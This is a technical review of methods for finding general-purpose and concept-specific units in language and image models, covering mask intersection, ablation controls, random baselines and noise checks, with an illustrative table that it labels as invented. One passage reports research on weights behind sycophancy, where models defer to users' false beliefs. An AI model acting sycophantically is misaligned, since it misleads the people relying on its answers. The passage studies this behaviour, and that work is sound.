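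Only the last definition roughly reconciles the two results, but it undermines the claim about task-specific units. Under that definition, masks from different tasks would share 60% to 65% of their units. This is about as much as masks from the same task share, if the within-task figure is a share of one mask. The comparison is imperfect because the masks within a task come from ten prompts each and are probably noisier than the task masks, which use 100.

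Kabakibo and colleagues may also have removed the core before computing the lower figure, though they don't mention doing so. Suppose two tasks share 70% of their masks, including a core of 60% that is common to all three tasks. Removing the core leaves 40% of each mask, and the two tasks share a quarter of what remains. That matches the reported figure, but chance alone would produce an overlap of about 21%.

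The case for general-purpose units therefore depends on the 60% figure, which, if correct, is well above the 16% expected by chance for three masks. But some units may have larger activations than others on almost any text, just as some weights have larger magnitudes. This would produce a common core even if those units serve no general purpose.

The benchmarks provide better evidence that the selected units matter, at least in the Llama models. Kabakibo and colleagues tested different ways of loading units with CoreInfer, an earlier method that computes only the units most active for a given prompt. On the question-answering benchmark SQuAD v2, Llama 3.2-3B scored 17.4% with all units loaded, 11.6% with the 70% that SelectInfer chose, and 0.3% with a random 70%. But in Qwen2.5-3B, loading a random 70% lowered the score only from 32.6% to 29.7%. SelectInfer's set combines the top 30% for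 the task with more units from a ranking across tasks, so the test can't isolate the contribution of general-purpose units.

### Units shared across languages

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) studied how languages share units. They gave the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B the same input in ten languages and counted a feed-forward unit as active if its value at the last token was above zero. For each input, they classified each unit as shared by all the languages, shared by some, specific to one, or inactive in all.

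Almost no unit kept its category across all the examples in a task, whereas in Stable Diffusion about half of a mask remained after intersection across 100 descriptions. This seems to be only weak evidence against a fixed set of general units, because requiring the same category in every example is as strict as combining masks with AND. In the task of naming capital cities, which had 348 examples, a unit with a 99% chance of being shared by all the languages in each example would have only about a 3% chance of being shared by them in every example. The share of units that keep their category in, say, 90% of examples would be more informative.

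The scores also differ, because Wang, Haddow and colleagues use only the sign of the activation at one token. Looking at more tokens changes the result considerably, since fewer than 0.8% of the units inactive at that token stayed inactive at every token of the input.

Wang, Haddow and colleagues also found that the percentage of units shared by some languages grew as they added languages, and they conclude that more languages encourage sharing. But if each larger set of languages includes the smaller one, the definitions guarantee that this percentage cannot fall. A unit that is active in two languages and inactive in a third stays in this category whatever languages are added, while other units can still enter it.

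The ablation experiments used XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has three possible answers. Switching off the units shared by all the languages, just under 10% of the total, lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 16.7% in English and from 41.8% to 3.5% in German. Switching off a similar number of units shared by only some languages lowered accuracy by less than two points in both languages. Switching off random units also made little difference.

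The units shared by all the languages also had the highest average contribution to the layer's output, so they may matter because they are strongly active rather than because they are shared. A fairer control would switch off equally active units that are not shared. German accuracy also fell far below the 33% expected from guessing, so the model may have stopped answering in the required form.

Later work tends to score units over a whole dataset instead of classifying them for each example, and finds more stable groups. Onami and colleagues selected units using training questions, and turning those units off also disabled the models on test questions, so the important units can't be entirely different for each example. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke Poech, 2025) separated units specific to a culture from those specific to a language.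 Zeroing the purely cultural units had about 76% of the effect of zeroing all the culture-specific ones, measured by perplexity on text about that culture. The effects on other cultures were minimal.

### Intersecting units across two models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, intersected masks from text models with masks from vision-language models. In each model, they found the units whose removal changed the layer's output by more than a set threshold on every mathematics prompt, then kept those found in both models. For query and key units, the score accounts for how removing the unit changes attention, so a key unit whose contribution the softmax cancels scores zero. This avoids a weakness of the Wanda score.

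Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B shared 4,703 of the 6,312 units selected in at least one of them, an IoU of 0.745. In four other pairs of models, the IoU ranged from 0.48 to 0.715. The shared units were mostly in the attention keys.

Common ancestry explains the overlap more simply than Cui and colleagues' interpretation, which is that different models converge on similar internal pathways. Reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward layer doesn't change what the network computes, so there is no reason to expect unit 500 in one model to match unit 500 in another trained independently. The positions are comparable here because the models in each pair come from the same family of language models. Even the pair with the lowest overlap, which Cui and colleagues describe as having different backbones, consists of two models based on Llama 3. The result still suggests that further training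 on images or mathematics leaves most of the important units in place.

Zeroing the shared units reduced the scores of three vision-language models to zero on every benchmark. Zeroing the same number of random units from the same layers and matrices did much less damage. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, zeroing random units lowered the score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, from 48.8 to 36.4, and on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, from 86.2 to 75.9.

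Cui and colleagues conclude that the shared units are both necessary for multi-step inference and specific to it. The ablation supports the first claim, but the zero on POPE counts against the second, because recognizing an object in a picture doesn't require multi-step inference. Their method has no equivalent of the general mask, so the intersection can include units that the models need to produce any answer. These units are good candidates for doing general work. But without ablating the important units found in only one of the two models, we can't tell whether the shared ones are more necessary.

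Concept Neuron Selection freezes its general weights, whereas Cui and colleagues move the vision-language model's weights for the shared units part of the way towards the text model's, using a low-rank approximation of the difference. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised the MathVista score from 48.8 to 53.3 and left the POPE score almost unchanged. Changing widely used units therefore needn't damage other abilities, at least when the change is small and comes from a closely related model.

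### What carries over from image models

Onami and colleagues' results suggest that subtracting shared units can work, but they don't validate the general mask in Stable Diffusion, which comes from a different kind of score.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, switched off 1% of the units in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 and measured the average drop in performance over four tasks. The drop depended heavily on how they chose the units. It was 1.2% for random units, 8.9% for the units with the highest average activation, and 18.4% for the units that scored highest on a combination of their contribution to the correct answer and how much that contribution depended on important attention heads.

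Wang, Hu and Jiang also grouped the selected units by the tasks that shared them. For every task except captioning, switching off a group shared by two tasks did the most damage, more than switching off the group shared by all four. This comparison somewhat favours pairs, because they report the most damaging of several pairs for each task, and the groups may differ in size. Still, a strict intersection can evidently miss some of the most important units.

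Contrasting similar inputs reduces measured sharing in language models, as it does in Forget-It-All. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested 46 tasks in six models, using pairs of inputs such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They scored each unit by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two inputs by a gradient, so a unit with the same activation for both scores zero, however much the model depends on it. The top 0.1% of units overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same domain, such as mathematics and computer code, and by 3.0% between domains. Replacing the selected activations with those from the alternative input lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. These results are good evidence for specialized units, but the low overlap provides little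 evidence about general ones because the contrast tends to exclude them.

The evidence for training only selected parameters is stronger in language models than in Stable Diffusion, where training random weights did nearly as well as training the concept mask. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, used a gradient-based score to select the top 10% of feed-forward units for each task in Llama-2-7B. Training only those units raised the average score on six classification tasks from 53.3 to 83.2, while training the same number of random units raised it only to 54.8.

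Leng and Xiong kept the units that tasks share. They found that training on one set of tasks generally helped more with other tasks when the selected units overlapped more, although training on classification didn't help with text generation. Subtracting shared units may therefore protect existing abilities but prevent some useful transfer. The same could be true of an image model learning a user's dog, since some of the weights it uses for other dogs might help it learn the new one.

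## Testing whether the selected weights do general work

So far, we know only that the general neurons score highly for every prompt. If they serve image generation as a whole, setting them to zero should damage the images for every prompt, including prompts unlike the 20 in the calibration set. If subtracting them leaves the weights for one concept, setting those weights to zero should damage that concept and little else. Liao and colleagues report neither experiment.

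Both results are necessary because each is easy to get without the other. Zeroing enough large weights breaks any model, so damage to every prompt doesn't by itself show that a mask found anything general. A successful concept mask doesn't show that the weights subtracted from it do general work either. If the general mask held only key weights whose contributions the softmax cancels, the concept mask could pass its test perfectly even though the subtracted weights did nothing.

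Research on language models has covered each half separately. Han and colleagues tested selectivity by ablating the top units for each of their 46 tasks and measuring accuracy on every other task, 2,070 pairs in all. Ablating the units for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. The difference was smaller for social reasoning, at 7.9% against 2.0%.

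Ji and colleagues tested generality in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing the 90 units, out of about 1.2 million, that stayed most active across their four kinds of prompt. Accuracy fell to zero on all four benchmarks, and perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 11.8 to 522. Zeroing 90 random units changed accuracy by about two points at most. However, the prompts they used to find these units came from the same four benchmarks, and they also tried different cut-offs on those benchmarks.

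Their results also show why one measure of damage isn't enough. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy again fell to zero everywhere, but perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 for random units. A model that still predicts text this well hasn't lost all its abilities, and may just have stopped giving answers in a usable form. Similarly, zeroing the general weights in Stable Diffusion's key and value matrices, which carry the text, might give attractive pictures that ignore the prompt. That would show the weights help the model follow prompts, but not that image generation depends on them. The test therefore needs a score for image quality as well as one for prompt matching.

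The test also needs to vary how much of the general mask is zeroed. The mask covers about 16% of the key and value weights, and zeroing all of it could push every score to the bottom, leaving no differences to compare. Zeroing random samples of the mask, such as 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of it, would show how the scores change as more weights are removed.

### Controls, in the order to run them

The simplest control is to zero the same number of random weights, drawn from the same layers in the same proportions, to check whether any mask of that size would do as much damage. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) did this for units that the language model Pythia-160M has in common with GPT-2. Zeroing these 2,672 of the model's 36,864 units did far more harm than zeroing the same number of other units from the same layers, over five random draws.

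A single random mask can be badly misleading. Onami and colleagues describe their models as almost unaffected by zeroing random units, but they give only one random result per task. On LEXam, the Swiss law benchmark, zeroing random units raised Qwen3-8B's score from 14.2% to 43.6% and lowered Gemma-3-12B's from 39.8% to 7.4%. A selected mask that is no different from $R$ random ones has a $1/(R+1)$ chance of doing the most damage, so twenty random masks are just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

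Random weights are mostly smaller than the ones in a general mask, so the next control uses random weights that match the mask's in magnitude. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used this control in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They zeroed 1,000 individual weights that support sycophancy, a language model's tendency to defer to a user's false beliefs, and compared this with zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar magnitude from the same matrices.

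Matching controls for size can change the conclusion. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) compared disturbing a massive activation with disturbing a random channel whose weights had the same norm, and concluded that magnitude explained an apparently special response. But in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), removing features tied to a single token still did more damage in Gemma-2-2B than removing random features of similar activation, even among the quarter with the smallest activations.

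For a general mask, there may be no weights of similar magnitude outside the mask to use as a control. In the extreme case, where the weights are normally distributed and the mask is the largest 16% by magnitude, every weight outside the mask is smaller than every weight inside it. One could instead match the total amount removed, as *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) did for sparse autoencoder features, by adding random features until their combined contribution had the same norm as the one under test. But the largest 16% of normal weights account for about 58% of the sum of squares, so even zeroing all the others would remove less.

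Testing a sample of the mask avoids this problem. If we ignore differences between inputs, a tenth of the general mask holds about 5.8% of the sum of squares, as much as a random 14% of the remaining weights. The comparison still isn't perfect, because the control zeroes about seven times as many weights.

The next test uses a magnitude-only mask, which selects the largest weights in each row without using prompts. If this mask does as much damage as a general mask of the same size, scoring and intersecting 20 prompts did not help find important weights. The weights could still do general work, but one could have found them by size alone.

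If the general mask does more damage than all these controls, the weights may still matter only because they supply a fixed amount, not because they help the model respond to the prompt. One can test this by zeroing them and adding back their average contribution as a constant. Ji and colleagues did something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by holding each of their 90 units at its average activation. Accuracy was still zero on all four benchmarks, so performance depends on these activations varying. In LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, replacing the massive activations with their averages did no harm.

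One can test the selection step on a model with random weights. Its images are meaningless even before ablation, but one can still score its weights and intersect the masks. Because the model has learned nothing, any general weights found this way come from the scoring, the architecture and the prompts. For Stable Diffusion, it would make sense to randomize only the key and value matrices and keep the trained text encoder, so that the inputs stay realistic. A weak trained model can't replace the random one, because it has still learned something. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 as a baseline because it fails their reasoning tasks, but its units still separated language from reasoning, presumably because GPT-2 has learned language.

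Testing on held-out prompts shows whether the damage is specific to the calibration set. Shapira and colleagues selected weights using two sets of questions, then tested them on a third set and on new wordings. For images, the held-out prompts should include subjects, styles and kinds of wording that the calibration set lacks.

Testing the concept mask also requires prompts designed to bring the concept back. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (Yang, Cao and Xu, 2024) studied models that had been retrained to avoid a concept using other researchers' methods. The channels most closely associated with the concept had low activations for ordinary prompts but became active again for adversarial ones, and the concept reappeared in the images. Testing with ordinary prompts alone can therefore overstate how much an ablation has removed.

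Selecting the weights again on a second, independent calibration set tests whether the mask depends on the particular prompts. When Shapira and colleagues repeated their selection with resampled examples, 70% to 85% of the weights were the same. Ablating the second mask should also reproduce the original effect, because two masks could share most of their weights and still differ in the few that cause it.

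The last control is to rerun the method without the subtraction, using a mask of the same size. This tests whether leaving the general weights alone helps, which it may not, even if those weights are important. Ji and colleagues did the opposite of Liao and colleagues and trained only their general units, using 10,000 mathematics examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell only from 70.9% to 69.8%, while training all the weights lowered it to 62.5%. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.6% to 51.2%, while full training lowered it to 31.4%. So training general units doesn't necessarily damage other abilities. But these weights moved only about a five-thousandth as far as they did in full training, and Ji and colleagues didn't test random units for comparison, so the benefit may come from changing the model very little.

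### Measuring the noise

None of these comparisons means much without knowing how far the results would move if one drew new prompts. Wilam built this into the study of OpenCoder-1.5B, starting from the list of prompt properties and their rates, which Wilam calls a declared distribution. For each element of Python, Wilam generated one set of prompts that use the element and another that contain the same word in a different role. For the `for` loop, the second set has "for" in comments, strings and names, among other places. A third set of ordinary code gives each unit's usual mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$ at that kind of position. The unit's reading is

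$$\pi_i = \underset{\text{element}}{\text{mean}}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right) - \underset{\text{word only}}{\text{mean}}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is its activation. Wilam calls the full list of readings, one per unit, a calibrated concept profile. The 5% of units with the largest readings are the element's carriers, 7,373 out of 147,456.

Wilam drew all the prompts twice from the same distribution. The distance between the two resulting profiles sets the noise level:

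$$d = \sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The median cosine was 0.986, which gives a $d$ of about 0.17, and Wilam expresses other differences as multiples of $d$. This probably understates the noise, because both draws use the same eight basic code shapes for each element. Wilam therefore resamples the shapes to get confidence intervals.

Two further checks test whether the procedure could produce a profile when there is no real difference to detect. One shuffles the labels marking whether a prompt uses the element or only contains the word. The other splits a single set in half and treats the halves as different sets. In the 31 elements with the necessary data, the real profile was typically 10.7 times the 95th percentile for shuffled labels and 12.8 times the 95th percentile for split halves.

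Even in the untrained model, the two profiles had a cosine of about 0.71, and the two sets of carriers overlapped by 28%, against 5% expected by chance. The overlap was 84% at the first training checkpoint, so training clearly matters. But overlap well above chance can occur without any training, which is a good reason to run this baseline on Stable Diffusion before interpreting the 53%.

Wilam then zeroed the carriers of 16 elements and measured the loss where Python's grammar fixes the next token. At the end of pretraining, the median loss rose by 0.40 nats more than for random sets of the same size, so the probability of the correct token fell by about a third relative to the random ablations. The effect was above the random average for 14 of the 16 elements, but it exceeded all 320 random sets for only eight. The random sets matched the carriers in number but not in magnitude, and Wilam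 notes that "ablation rewards size". When Wilam calculated each unit's usual behaviour without regard to position, the selection admitted units that are large only because of their position, and the median effect rose to 0.73 nats. The results come from one model, and Wilam lists replication on a second as still to be done.

A general mask collects weights that are always strong. The profile can't be used to find these, because standardizing each unit by its ordinary behaviour and subtracting the second set removes whatever is always strong. The closest equivalent to a general weight is a unit that carries many elements. Units that carry `for` are up to five times as common among these as they would be if spread evenly.

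The same checks apply here. Two independent draws of calibration prompts would give two general masks, and the difference in damage from ablating each one would give the noise level for the ablation.

Shuffling labels would test the concept mask. One could pool captions of a dog with the varied prompts, deal them at random into groups of five and 20, and treat the group of five as if it described one concept. A weight with recurrence rate $f$ then enters the false concept mask with probability

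$$f^{5}\,(1-f^{20}).$$

For a rate of 0.92, this is about 53%. A nearly general weight is more likely than not to end up in a "concept mask" that corresponds to no concept, because it is much more likely to appear in all five masks than in all 20. A real concept mask has to do more targeted damage than these false ones.

The split-half check would involve building a mask from each half of the varied prompts and subtracting one mask from the other. With 20 prompts in each half, a weight that is selected on any given prompt with probability $f$ remains after the subtraction with probability $f^{20}(1-f^{20})$, which never exceeds 25%. Whatever remains is noise from the strict AND rule.

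### How the separation can fail

A weight may serve both the concept and something else. The sycophancy experiment is a good example, because its selection resembles a concept mask. Shapira and colleagues excluded the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 of the rest whose removal should most reduce sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic, and their performance on standard benchmarks barely changed. But they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even when the correction was right. A separate search that used only claims from such sources found about a third of the same weights.

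A broad set of unrelated prompts can miss this kind of damage, so the test should also include closely related concepts. Working with image models, Yang and colleagues chose not to prune the channels they had linked to a concept, because some channels control general properties such as colour or material. A mask for golden retrievers might therefore damage images of other dogs or other golden objects while leaving images of boats and houses intact.

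If every calibration prompt describes a photograph, weights for photographs will look general. Zeroing the general mask should then damage photographs more than line drawings, so greater damage on calibration prompts than on held-out prompts would suggest this problem. Ablating the concept mask for a photographic style would also have too little effect, because that mask would be missing those weights.

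The choice of cut-off can also determine the result, as it did for Onami and colleagues. Researchers can address this by reporting results across the full range of cut-offs, with random masks at each one, or by fixing the cut-off before seeing any ablation results. Han and colleagues found the same pattern of overlap at cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%, so their separation is much less likely to be an artefact of the cut-off.

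If the weights were selected for their size rather than their use, the general mask will do no more damage than random masks of weights with matching magnitudes. It may also do somewhat more damage, which would mean that size explains only part of the damage.

Finally, other weights may make up for the missing ones, so that important weights look useless. Onami and colleagues found that zeroing a task's top 100 units or fewer did little to its accuracy, while the decline came between about 100 and 1,000. This could be compensation, or just many small effects adding up. To distinguish them, one can split a mask into two halves, $A$ and $B$, and compare the damage $D$ from zeroing each half with the damage from zeroing both:

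$$D(A\cup B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

A value well above zero suggests that each half was compensating for the loss of the other. The measure should be continuous, such as the denoising loss, because accuracy can hold steady until the damage passes a threshold and then drop suddenly. The model should also not be trained between the ablation and the test. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, continued training rebuilt a massive activation after its removal.

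### Reading a set of results

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the percentage of images in which a classifier recognizes the subject of the prompt after the weights in each of four masks are zeroed separately in a pretrained model. The concept is the golden retriever, because a model has to be able to generate a concept before an ablation can remove it. The random rows give the average and range over 100 masks that match the mask above them in layer and total amount removed.

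| Weights set to zero | Calibration prompts | Held-out prompts | Golden retrievers | Other dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 92 | 91 |
| A tenth of the general mask | 49 | 47 | 50 | 48 |
| Random, matching the general sample | 74 (69–79) | 72 (66–77) | 75 (68–81) | 74 (67–80) |
| Concept mask | 86 | 84 | 17 | 68 |
| Random, matching the concept mask | 86 (83–89) | 85 (81–88) | 88 (83–91) | 87 (82–90) |

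Zeroing the general sample lowers performance on held-out prompts by 41 points. Zeroing matched random weights lowers it by 16, so about 25 points of the loss depend on which weights one removes. Performance on calibration prompts also falls by 41 points, so there is no sign that the mask is specific to those prompts. These results would be good evidence that the general weights do general work, at least in following prompts.

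The concept mask removes most golden retrievers and affects held-out prompts no more than random masks do. But recognition of other dogs falls to 68%, well below the range for random masks, so some of the masked weights evidently help generate dogs in general, not just golden retrievers.

Different values in a few cells would change the conclusion. If the random masks matching the general sample had averaged 48% on held-out prompts, the number of weights zeroed would explain nearly all the damage. If the score on held-out prompts had stayed at 70% while the score on calibration prompts fell to 49%, the general mask would partly reflect the choice of calibration prompts. If zeroing the general sample had left every score near 90%, its weights could be inert or other weights could be compensating, and the next step would be to zero larger samples. If zeroing the weights in the concept mask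 had lowered the score on held-out prompts to 50% as well as removing retrievers, the subtraction would have left general weights in the concept mask.
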